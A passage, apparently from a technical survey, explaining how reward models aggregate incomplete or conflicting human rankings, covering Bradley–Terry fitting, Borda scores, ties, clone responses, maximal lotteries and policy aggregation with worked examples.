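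*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) defines the probability of an incomplete ranking as the sum of the probabilities of all complete rankings that fit it. For a list of top choices, that sum equals the product above. The model therefore puts the unranked options below the ranked ones without treating the unranked options as tied. It assumes that a rater would order the options she left unranked roughly as the other raters would, whereas the averaged rule gives them all the same value. Both methods assume that where a rater stops is unrelated to her preferences.

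### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

Bradley–Terry fitting puts the options in the same order as the Borda score if every rater compares every pair and each option has its own unrestricted score. This holds even if the raters don't behave as the model assumes.

If s_i rises slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the number of wins the model predicts for option i minus the number it actually has. The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss, so these two numbers must be equal for every option. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to Ernst Zermelo, whose work preceded Bradley and Terry's.

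Now give each option an extra half-win per rater against itself, which adds the same amount to the predicted and actual totals. Every option then faces the same set of opponents, so its predicted wins per rater are

f(s_i) = the sum over all options j of 1/(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

The function f is the same for every option and always rises with s_i, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. On a complete ballot, an option beats every option ranked below it, so its number of wins equals its Borda points.

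The forty complete ballots in the example give these scores:

| Option | Borda score | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 1.31 |
| B | 70 | 0.31 |
| D | 50 | −0.31 |
| A | 20 | −1.31 |

Borda points and fitted scores put the options in the same order, but the gaps are not in quite the same proportion. C's lead over B is 1.5 times B's lead over D in Borda points and about 1.65 times in fitted scores. The model also predicts that 73% of raters prefer C to B, whereas these raters split 20 to 20. This mismatch arises because fitting matches each option's total wins rather than the result of each pair.

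A fitted gap measures how widely raters agree on a preference but not how strongly they hold it. If the list has only two options and 90% of raters prefer the first, it scores log 9, or about 2.2, higher than the second, whether their preference is mild or strong.

### Hidden disagreement

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the Borda result for data with *hidden context*, meaning anything, such as the rater's identity, that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. They draw pairs uniformly at random and count equal utilities as half a win each. They also add a small penalty for large scores, because otherwise the score of an option that won every comparison would grow without limit.

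Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 0.05 units of utility from the information, while the other 20% each gain 0.6. Including it raises average utility by 0.08, but users prefer the response without it in four out of five comparisons, so the reward model learns to score that response higher.

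Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted order generally matches the order of average utility if raters' utilities vary around each option's average in the same way for every option, and independently across options. Without such an assumption, no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always recover that order, however many comparisons it has.

They also show that Borda scores measure average percentiles, not average utilities. An option's percentile depends on the other options on the list, so adding near-copies of one option can change the results.

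The same paper offers a way to detect disagreement. Instead of one score, the model learns a distribution of scores for each response, for example a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The researchers then calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores/(variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response).

A value near 1 means the responses explain nearly all the variation in the scores, while a low value means much of it comes from hidden context.

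They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With normal distributions, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The corresponding values for a version with a fixed set of possible scores were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The method thus detected the mixture without labels showing which standard the raters had used for each pair. But careless labelling also counts as hidden context, so a low r² doesn't prove that raters hold different values.

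The distributions can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues used prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and checked whether the reward model preferred that answer to a safe one. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the prompts. Judging responses by the lowest 1% of the fixed-score distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

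### Half-wins or missing comparisons

A developer can keep the Borda result on truncated ballots by counting each pair of unranked options as half a win for each. On a ballot that ranks k of m options, an unranked option loses to all k ranked options and gets half a win against each of the other m − k − 1 unranked ones. Its total is (m − k − 1)/2, the same as its score under the averaged rule. The ranked options keep their usual points. Every pair again has one result per rater, so the proof applies and the fitted order matches the order of the averaged scores.

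On the hundred ballots, B comes first, A and C tie for second, and D comes last. The half-wins also change how large the gaps look. Forty raters prefer C to D, none prefers D to C, and sixty leave both unranked. Counting each of those sixty ballots as half a win for C and half a win for D gives C 70 wins and D 30.

Leaving out the unranked pairs avoids inventing results for them. It produces these win rates:

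| Option | Wins | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 260 | 53.8% |
| B | 130 | 220 | 59.1% |
| C | 100 | 180 | 55.6% |
| D | 50 | 180 | 27.8% |

C now ranks above A. The Bradley–Terry scores put the options in the same order, with B 0.18 above A, C 0.10 above A and D 0.88 below A.

The Borda result no longer applies because the options don't face the same opponents equally often. A and B meet in 100 comparisons, but C and D meet in only 40. Even the win rate can then give a different order from the fitted scores. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 90 of 100, and nobody compares A with C. B has the higher win rate, 65% to 60%, but A gets the higher score because it beat the stronger opponent.

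Fitting corrects for how strong each option's opponents were, but it doesn't recover the missing raters' views. All the data comparing C with D comes from the forty raters who completed their ballots. If those raters differ from the sixty who stopped early, the scores reflect the difference.

Some developers reduce each pair to the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda rule with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. On the hundred ballots, B beats C and D and ties with A. A beats D and ties with B and C, while C beats only D. B still comes first, but A is now ahead of C.

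### Raters who report more pairs

Dropping the unranked pairs also gives more weight to raters who rank more options. A complete ballot supplies six comparisons and a ballot with one name supplies three, so the forty complete ballots contribute 240 of the 420. In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss study how much each comparison should count if its weight may depend only on how many pairs the rater reports. Their rules add up the weights of the comparisons that agree with each possible outcome and choose the outcome with the highest total.

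One option is to weight every comparison equally. This is provably the only weighting that satisfies a weak form of majority rule, under which the group's result must not contradict the majority's preference between A and B if no rater compares A or B with anything else. Any other weighting would sometimes let a minority win because its ballots were a different length from the majority's.

The other option is to give every rater the same total weight and divide it equally among her comparisons, so each comparison's weight is inversely proportional to the number she reports. Suppose one rater reports only A over B and another reports only C over D, and they then agree to both report both pairs. If every comparison had the same weight, the agreement would make each preference count twice, but with inverse weights it changes nothing. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that only inverse weights have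 this property for groups whose members report equally many pairs. No weighting has it for all groups, and none combines it with the majority condition.

On complete ballots, all these weightings choose the Borda winner. On truncated ballots, the result also depends on how the rule treats an unlisted option. Terzopoulou and Endriss treat it as not compared with anything, as in their shortsighted Borda rule. Here, the named answer counts as beating the other three.

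The table shows fitted scores for the hundred ballots, relative to A:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked pairs as half-wins | 0 | **0.10** | 0 | −0.51 |
| Unranked pairs dropped, equal weight per comparison | 0 | **0.18** | 0.10 | −0.88 |
| Unranked pairs dropped, equal weight per rater | **0** | −0.10 | −0.62 | −1.49 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0 | 0.29 | **0.35** | −0.23 |

Equal weight per rater makes A the winner, because each comparison on a short ballot then counts twice as much as one on a complete ballot. Developers have a reason to use equal weight per rater if they want raters to have an equal say about a question of values. If each comparison is instead evidence about a quality that everyone is trying to measure, equal weight per comparison makes more sense, because a rater who makes twice as many comparisons provides more evidence.

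Plackett–Luce puts C first, but it fits these ballots badly. Its scores imply that out of a hundred raters, about 22 would put A first, 29 B, 31 C and 17 D. The actual numbers are 40, 40, 20 and 0. The model assumes that all raters share one set of scores and differ only by noise, so it can't describe an answer that 40 raters put first and 30 put last.

### Which pairs recover the Plackett–Luce scores

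Even if raters follow the Plackett–Luce model, some ways of breaking their rankings into pairs give the wrong scores. A method is *consistent* if its estimates approach the true scores as the number of raters grows. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues prove in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that using all the pairs in a complete ranking is consistent. For a top-k ballot, using every pair that includes at least one ranked option is also consistent. But comparing only neighbouring places, such as first with second and second with third, is consistent only if all the options are equally good.

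Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, identify which ways of breaking complete rankings into pairwise comparisons are consistent. Khetan and Oh explain that, for consistency, a developer who compares the option at a given rank with any lower option must compare it with all lower options and give those comparisons equal weight.

A common mistake is to compare the ranked options only with one another. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 4, and raters rank their top two. The odds that a rater prefers A to B are then 2 to 1. A ballot ranking A first and B second has a probability of 4/10 × 2/6 = 0.133, and the reverse has a probability of 2/10 × 4/8 = 0.1, so the odds among ballots that list both are only 4 to 3. These ballots overstate B's strength relative to A because they leave out the raters who put B last. Including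 the comparisons with each rater's unranked option removes the bias.

Other kinds of ballots can cause bias even if the developer uses every pair they contain. Suppose a rater says only that B is the best of four answers and A the worst. The developer can use the comparisons of B with the other three, but not those of C and D with A, because the rater didn't compare C with D. If another rater calls A and B acceptable and C and D unacceptable, without ranking the answers within either group, none of the four comparisons between the groups is usable. Khetan and Oh note that if a developer includes such pairs with equal weight, some error can remain even with infinitely many raters.

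A developer with a short list can avoid the problem by working with the ballots' full probabilities. Four options have only 24 complete rankings, so a computer can easily add up the probabilities of those that fit each ballot. The calculation becomes impractical on long lists. If a rater reports only which option is in place p, each evaluation has to cover (p − 1)! possible orders of the options above it.

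Truncated rankings don't have this difficulty, since the product formula gives their probability directly. But all these guarantees require the form of the ballot to be fixed before the rater answers. Khetan and Oh leave to future research the case where the ballot's form depends on the rater's preferences, so their theorem doesn't cover raters who stop ranking when they run out of answers they like.

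In simulations by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, fitting from all pairs was about as accurate as maximum-likelihood fitting of the whole rankings, and much faster. With ten options and 100 rankings, the average squared error fell as raters filled more places, and the improvements were statistically significant up to the seventh place. The pairwise method did worse than maximum likelihood on the sushi rankings, which the researchers attribute mainly to the Plackett–Luce model fitting those rankings poorly.

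Breaking rankings into pairs also discards information. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) recovers some of it by breaking rankings into comparisons among larger sets, which takes more computation. It also notes that no consistent way of breaking rankings exists for models with a general form of noise instead of Plackett–Luce's Gumbel noise.

### Declared ties

A rater who calls two answers equally good has compared them, but a rater who leaves both unranked may not have. The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) says that rankings of language models commonly work around this by counting a tie as half a win for each side. According to *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025), Glickman's 1999 method for rating players whose strength changes over time treats draws the same way.

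Other models give ties a probability of their own. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces them back to Glenn and David in 1960. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses two later ones to rank language models:

| Model | Probability that i wins | How ties depend on the options |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and Kupper (1967) | v_i/(v_i + κv_j) | Equal options tie with probability (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) |
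| Davidson (1970) | v_i/(v_i + v_j + ν√(v_i v_j)) | Equal options tie with probability ν/(2 + ν) |

In both models, ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows. In Davidson's model, the comparisons that don't end in a tie still follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so dropping the ties wastes information but doesn't bias the scores. In Rao and Kupper's model, dropping them distorts the gaps between scores.

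Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply Rao and Kupper's model to reward training. In most preference datasets, raters have to choose a winner, and they assume that raters who see no difference choose at random. On average, this has the same effect as counting each tie as half a win for each response. They prove that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting then makes every gap too small. For example, if equal responses would tie half the time (κ = 3), a true gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.77.

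This shrinkage can affect how the trained system behaves. Under the standard training objective that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(β × gap), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With β at 10, reducing a gap from 1 to 0.77 makes that factor about ten times smaller.

Liu and colleagues propose a correction for data without ties. They also fine-tuned models on data in which open-source language models labelled the ties, and the version that included ties did better than ordinary Bradley–Terry. They had no human-labelled ties to test it on, so this is only weak evidence about human raters.

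A tie model would handle blanks poorly because it would treat the sixty ballots that leave both C and D unranked as judgements that the two are about equally good. None of those raters made that judgement, and all forty who did compare C and D preferred C.

### Separate statements about pairs

Treating unmentioned options as equal can even cancel something a rater said. Suppose a rater compares answers one pair at a time, with a fifth answer, E, added to the list. She prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E. The developer turns each statement into a small utility function that gives the preferred answer +½, the other −½ and every unmentioned answer 0, then adds the five functions together:

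| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five functions | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gaps fitted together | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | −1 | −1 |

A and B get the same sum, although the rater preferred A in her only direct comparison of the two. B's sum is as high as A's because B appears in more statements. If she also said that B is better than a sixth answer, B would score higher than A.

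The second row comes from a different method, which treats each statement as a target for one gap, here always 1. The developer sets B to 0 and chooses the other utilities to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the fitted gaps and their targets. D and E then lie exactly 1 below B. A, B and C can't all be 1 apart, so the fit puts A 0.67 above B and B 0.67 above C. Adding a sixth answer below B would not affect A's lead.

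This method also handles redundant comparisons sensibly. If the rater had said only that A is better than B and B is better than C, the fitted gap between A and C would be 2. Adding her statement that A is better than C, which has a target gap of 1, reduces the fitted gap to 1.33. In the sum of functions, the same statement increases the gap from 1 to 2.

If some statements contain many pairs, the developer can average the squared differences within each statement, so that a long list doesn't outweigh a single comparison. This is close to giving each rater's ballot equal weight. The developer can also give a weak preference both a smaller target and less weight in the fit.

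The method needs comparisons that link all the options, directly or through others. If a rater says only that A is better than C and B is better than D, those comparisons don't determine how far apart A and B are. The developer can give both pairs the same average score, but that is a convention that doesn't come from the rater's answers. Bradley–Terry fitting has the same limitation.

### Scores that depend on features

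All the results so far are for methods that give each option its own unrestricted score. A reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text, and changing the score of one response also changes the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which a score is a weighted sum of known features. It proves that fitting such scores with the Bradley–Terry loss can put an option above one that every rater prefers to it.

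An invented example shows how this happens. An answer can contain humour, personal opinion and follow-up questions. Each third of the raters likes a different one of these features and dislikes the other two. A full amount of the feature they like is worth 3 to them, and a full amount of either of the others is worth −1. The list contains a plain answer with none of the features, three answers with a full amount of one feature each, and a mixture with a tenth of the full amount of all three.

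Every rater prefers the mixture to the plain answer, because the mixture is worth 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 to each of them and the plain answer is worth 0. But two-thirds of the raters dislike any given feature. If every rater compares every pair, Bradley–Terry fitting gives each feature a weight of about −0.63. The mixture then scores −0.19 and the plain answer 0, so the reward model reverses a unanimous preference. With unrestricted scores, the mixture would come first.

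The problem arises because three weights must account for all the comparisons. The answers with a full dose differ greatly in their features, so comparisons involving them influence the weights more than the comparison between the mixture and the plain answer, which differ only slightly.

The theorem covers a wide range of convex losses, not just Bradley–Terry's, and holds even when every pair has the same number of comparisons. Ge and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores can contradict the majority even when some set of weights would agree with the majority on every pair. They construct a different rule that still uses linear scores but respects both unanimous preferences and such majorities.

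The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how often they occur. It also treats the features as fixed, while many developers train them along with the weights. But Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. A developer with a fixed list of behaviours can avoid the problem by giving each one its own score. One who trains a reward model on the rankings can check whether the model reverses any preference that all or nearly all raters share.

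## How the list of options changes the scores

A behaviour's Borda score can rise or fall when the developer changes the other options on the list, because the score counts only wins against those options. Adding an option gives points to every behaviour that raters rank above it, and they rank some behaviours above it more often than others.

### Red, green and blue

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda scores are:

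| Colours on the list | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue and green | **7** | 6 | 2 |
| Red and blue | 2 | **3** | – |

All five people prefer red to green, so adding green gives red five more points. It gives blue only three more, and the two-point difference reverses the result.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the group's choice between two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. The Borda rule violates this condition here because the group's choice between red and blue changed although nobody's ranking of those two did. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy this condition while also respecting unanimous preferences and not giving one person all the power.

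Maura-Rivero and colleagues find red's victory counterintuitive, but it is correct under the equiprobable-utility assumption, because green's position in a ranking is evidence of how strongly the person feels about red and blue. With only two colours, a first choice has an expected utility of 0.67 and a second choice 0.33. Every preference then has the same expected strength, so the larger group wins. With green on the list, red's two supporters put green between red and blue, while blue's three supporters put red and blue next to each other. The expected utility gap between red and blue is 0.5 for each of red's supporters and 0.25 for each of blue's, so red wins by 1.0 to 0.75.

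That argument rests on the assumption that green is an independent draw from the same distribution as red and blue. If the developer wrote green as a slightly worse version of red, red's supporters would put green just below red however much they disliked blue. Green's position would then give no information about the gap between red and blue.

The literature on reward learning also uses the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a property that differs from Arrow's and is due to Luce (1959). Under Luce's version, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is available. The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models both have this property. Suppose half of all people prefer dogs to cats, and someone adds "felines" to the list as another word for cats. Dogs should still get half of the first choices. But Luce's property keeps the odds between dogs and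 cats at 1 to 1, so if cats and felines are equally popular, dogs fall to a third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that reward learning can therefore satisfy Luce's condition and violate Arrow's.

### Maximal lotteries

As an alternative to the Borda order, Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a *maximal lottery*, which assigns each option a probability of being chosen. To compare lottery p with lottery q, we draw one option from each and let the raters vote between them. If the matrix M contains every option's margin over every other, the expected margin for p is pᵀMq. Lottery p is maximal if this margin is at least 0 for every q.

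In the colour example, blue beats each of the other colours by 3 votes to 2, so the maximal lottery always chooses blue, whether or not green is on the list. Majorities can also form a cycle, as when two out of three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The maximal lottery then gives each colour a probability of one third.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons generated from simulated people. After standard reward training, the model answered "red" almost always when green was on the list and "blue" when it wasn't. A method designed to approximate maximal lotteries produced "blue" in both cases. When preferences formed a cycle, standard training settled on one arbitrary colour, while the other method gave each colour about a third of the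 time. Both methods behaved as the theory predicts on this toy problem, but the experiment doesn't show which results real raters would prefer.

A maximal lottery produces probabilities instead of scores, so a developer can't use it to measure how far apart two behaviours are. On the hundred ballots, A and B tie head to head and neither loses to C or D, so every lottery between A and B is maximal. C and D both get a probability of 0, although C is much more popular than D.

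Halpern and colleagues add that exact duplicates don't disturb a maximal lottery but near-duplicates can, however similar they are. Suppose 501 of 1,000 raters prefer B to A, so the lottery always chooses B. The developer then adds B′, a slight rewording of B. A beats B′ by 501 to 499 because two raters rank A below B but above B′, and B′ beats B by the same margin. These majorities form a cycle, and the lottery's probability of choosing A rises from 0 to one third.

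### Short ballots on longer lists

The length of the list also affects how much a short ballot counts. If a rater names one option out of m, its lead over each of her blanks, in units of utility, is:

| Rule | Lead over each blank | 4 options | 19 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | (m − 1)/(m + 1) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Averaged | m/(2(m + 1)) | 0.4 | 0.475 |
| Optimistic | 1/(m + 1) | 0.2 | 0.05 |

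A rater who names only A thus counts for more on a longer list under the pessimistic and averaged rules, and for much less under the optimistic rule. Suppose another rater ranks every option, with C first and A last. Under the optimistic rule, it takes three ballots naming only A to cancel her preference for C over A on a list of four options, and 18 on a list of 19. Under the averaged rule, it takes 1.5 ballots on the shorter list and about 1.9 on the longer one. Under the pessimistic rule, it takes one ballot whatever the length of the list.

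The increase under the averaged rule is reasonable if the rater compared all 19 options. The best of 19 random draws has an expected utility of 0.95, compared with 0.8 for the best of four, so her choice is stronger evidence that A is good. But if the 15 extra options are rewordings of the original four, she has still chosen among only four behaviours, and the lead should have stayed at 0.4.

### Clones on the hundred ballots

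A *clone* is an option that is nearly identical to another on the list. Lists of AI responses contain many clones because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, developers usually generate the candidates with a language model, which tends to repeat a few typical answers and styles. The same answer appears several times with different wording, order or length. The number of versions that raters see depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, so it is weak evidence of what people want.

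Here is what clones do to the hundred ballots under the averaged rule. D is the answer in which the assistant declines to help, and B is the one that sets out the arguments on each side. Raters who completed their ballots put the versions of an answer next to each other, with each version ahead equally often:

| List | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four answers | 160 | **170** | 160 | 110 |
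| Two versions of D | 220 | **230** | **230** | 160 each |
| Three versions of D | 280 | 290 | **300** | 210 each |
| Two versions of B, with supporters naming one | **220** | 205 each | 210 | 160 |
| Two versions of B, with supporters naming both | 210 | **220 each** | 200 | 150 |

Extra versions of D determine which option wins, even though D itself can't win. Each new version gives an option one point for every rater who ranks that option above D, and half a point for every rater who leaves both unranked. C gains 70 points this way, while A and B gain 60 each.

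Cloning B can make it lose, which wouldn't happen with complete ballots. If the twenty raters who named only B now split evenly between its two versions, and each leaves the other version unranked despite liking it almost as much, B drops from first place to third and A wins. If they list both versions, B still wins. The result depends on whether B's supporters list an answer they consider a repeat of their first choice.

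### How clones shift learned rewards

Reward models have the same weakness because Bradley–Terry fitting follows the Borda order. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show this with three types of rater who disagree about responses a, b and c. A randomly chosen rater prefers a to b with probability 0.64, b to c with probability 0.64, and c to a with probability 0.55. They add up each response's chances of beating every response on the list, including 0.5 against itself:

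| List | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | **1.59** | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| a, b, c and an exact copy of c | 2.04 | **2.14** | 1.91 |

The copy adds a second easy comparison for option b and a second difficult one for option a, so option b overtakes option a. Fitted rewards change in the same way.

A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-duplicates are harder to handle. Procaccia and colleagues represent each response by a vector of numbers, such as an *embedding*, which places texts with similar meanings close together. They call a method *robust to approximate clones* if, for every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ, and the two similar responses get scores within δ of each other. The definition applies when the data match the true preference frequencies. In a small sample,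 comparisons with a clone can provide new information, so the scores may reasonably change.

Their solution gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. A response's weight is the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other response on the list. For a square with sides of length 1, they calculate these weights:

| Position of the response | Weight with three responses | Weight after adding a clone |
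|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the clone | – | 0.395 |

The clone takes nearly all of the original response's weight because it is closer to the emptier part of the square. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone, and the other weights barely change. The uneven split does little harm because raters rank both versions almost the same against other responses.

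When the reward model is fitted, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. The resulting scores rank the responses by their weighted average win rate. If a, b and c each had a weight of one third, and c then shared its third with its copy, the win rates would stay at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, and a would still rank first.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones as long as the difference between a rater's rewards for two responses is at most some fixed multiple of the distance between them. But a single "not" can reverse an answer's meaning, and an embedding may still place the two versions close together. The multiple is then very large, and the guarantee may apply only to responses much closer together than those two. Halpern and colleagues note that the weights also depend on the chosen embedding, the measure of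 distance and the boundaries of the space. The developer therefore has to decide what makes two responses similar, although the method removes the need to find every duplicate.

The paper's experiment used a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but descriptions about art overtook them once the researchers added clones. With the weighted method, the averages hardly changed. Procaccia and colleagues present this as an illustration and draw no conclusion about how often clones cause problems in practice.

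They also point out that their theory assumes that every pair is compared many times, whereas a new response often appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one option. Grouping would also help with truncated ballots, because a rater who sees one response from each group can't leave a clone of her favourite out of her ranking.

### Choosing what to compare with

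Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn comparison response. On an ordinary list, every option is equally likely to be drawn, but in reward training the odds depend on the process that generates the candidates. If a model produces nine formal answers for every casual one, doing well against formal answers counts nine times as much as doing well against casual ones.

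Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, proposes choosing these weights deliberately. He shows that under the usual equal weights, clones can overturn a majority of any size. Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer B to A, and the developer adds nine slightly worse versions of A, which every rater ranks directly below A. A now leads B by 10 points on each of the ten ballots that favour A, for a total of 100. B leads A by one point on each of the other 90, for a total of 90, so A wins.

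Everyone in this example prefers A to its nine inferior versions. Nehring argues that options like these should have no weight as comparisons. His *Pluri-Borda rule* achieves this by weighting each option by the share of raters who put it first. An option's score is then the chance that one random rater prefers it to another random rater's favourite, with a tie counting as half. In the colour example, no rater puts green first, so it has no weight. Blue scores 0.54 and red 0.44, whether or not green is on the list.

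The rule suits truncated ballots well because every ballot with at least one name contains a first choice. On the hundred ballots, A and B each have a weight of 0.4, C has 0.2 and D has none. If pairs of unranked options count as half a win for each, B wins with 0.52, followed by A with 0.50, C with 0.46 and D with 0.38. Extra versions of D no longer change the result. But if there are two versions of B and its supporters name only one, A still wins, by 0.52 to 0.49, because changing the weights can't restore a preference that raters left off their ballots. A also wins, by 0.54 to 0.51, if the two versions of B share one quarter of the total weight, an approach similar to Procaccia and colleagues' method.

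Nehring concedes that his rule has odd consequences. Suppose 51 raters rank three options A, B, C, another 20 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 29 rank them C, B, A. B wins by 0.556 to A's 0.505, although a majority puts A first. If the 29 raters move B above C, C has no first places and therefore no weight, so B's extra first places make it lose to A by 0.495 to 0.505. B and C are also adjacent on every ballot, which makes them clones in voting theory, yet removing C from the original ballots makes A win. Nehring replies that raising B on some ballots also changes how much weight the comparison with C should get, so it is reasonable for the winner to change.

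The probabilities in a maximal lottery can also serve as weights. If one option beats every other head to head, the resulting method picks it. Otherwise, at least three options are tied, and the developer still has to choose among them.

### Whole policies as options

Every method so far starts from a finite list of options. A policy that governs an AI system's behaviour can act differently in every situation and can choose at random, so there are infinitely many policies to compare. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) replaces the list with the space of all possible policies.

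They start from a *Markov decision process*, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A policy's *occupancy* d(s, a) is the long-run share of time that the system spends in state s taking action a. If rater i assigns a reward Rᵢ(s, a) to that combination, her average return from the policy is

Jᵢ = the sum over all s and a of d(s, a) × Rᵢ(s, a).

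The possible occupancies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. Each point in it represents one way of behaving. A policy's rank for a rater is the fraction of the polytope's volume where her return is lower than the policy's. This equals the probability that she prefers the policy to one picked uniformly from the polytope. The Borda score is the sum of these ranks over all raters. Doubling all of a rater's rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change her ranks, so raters' utilities don't have to share a common unit.

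It does need a complete reward function for each rater, which a truncated ranking can't supply. Alamdari and colleagues suggest inferring the rewards from how people act.

A single question with four possible answers has one state, and the occupancies are the probabilities of giving each answer. If a rater values only answer A, a policy that gives A with probability x has a rank of 1 − (1 − x)³. A policy that gives A half the time therefore ranks above 87.5% of all policies.

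Some rules are much easier to compute than others in this setting. The table assumes that the developer has a procedure for estimating volumes:

| Rule | What it looks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum quantile | The highest rank for the rater who ranks the policy lowest | Polynomial time, to any chosen accuracy |
| Proportional veto core | A policy that no group of raters can block, where x% of raters can veto x% of the space | Polynomial time |
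| Approval at level α | The policy that most raters rank above a share α of all policies | Easy for α up to about 0.37, NP-hard above 0.875 |
| Plurality | The policy that is a favourite of the most raters | NP-hard even to approximate well |
| Borda | The highest sum of ranks | Unknown |

A problem is "NP-hard" if an algorithm that solved every case of it quickly could also be used to solve a large class of famously difficult problems quickly. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that Borda is NP-hard too. They can approximate it with general optimisation software, and they have a faster method for cases where the best policy gives every rater a high enough return.

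They also prove that the policy at the polytope's centre of gravity ranks above at least 1/e of the space, or about 37%, for every rater, whatever the raters want. No higher share can be guaranteed in general. For example, suppose there are four answers and four raters, who each object to a different answer. Any policy gives some answer at least a quarter of the time, and the rater who objects to that answer ranks the policy above at most (3/4)³ of the space, or about 42%. This limit falls towards 1/e as the number of answers and raters grows. The proof in the paper has each rater favour a different action, but the limit applies when each rater objects to a different one. A policy that every rater ranks above at least a share q of the space also gets at least q times the highest possible Borda score.

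Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. The simulation had 243 states and six actions, and raters differed in which warehouses they cared about and in how large their penalties were. The researchers estimated ranks from 500,000 random policies. They then rescaled each rater's return to run from 0 to 1 and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. They also calculated Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the returns:

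| What the rule maximises | Gini, 5 raters | Nash welfare, 5 raters | Gini, 10 raters | Nash welfare, 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Return of the worst-off rater | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda score | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Lowest rank | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Maximising total return almost ignored one rater, while the two rank-based methods treated raters far more equally. However, the return-based rules used the raters' original reward scales, which the researchers had drawn at random, whereas the evaluation used rescaled returns. Adding up the rescaled returns would also have removed the effect of the arbitrary scales, but the experiment didn't include that method. The results therefore show the danger of adding rewards in different units, but they don't show that ranks are the best remedy.

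Using volumes also involves an ethical choice, because it applies the principle of indifference to policies by making equal volumes of behaviour count equally. Suppose one rater values only answer A and another values only answer B. If A and B are the only answers, the two raters' ranks add up to 1 for every policy, so all policies have the same Borda score. If the list also includes an answer C that neither rater wants, alternating evenly between A and B gets a rank of 0.75 from each rater, for a total of 1.5, while always giving A gets a total of 1. If the developer lists C twice in different wordings, the total for alternating rises to 1.75.

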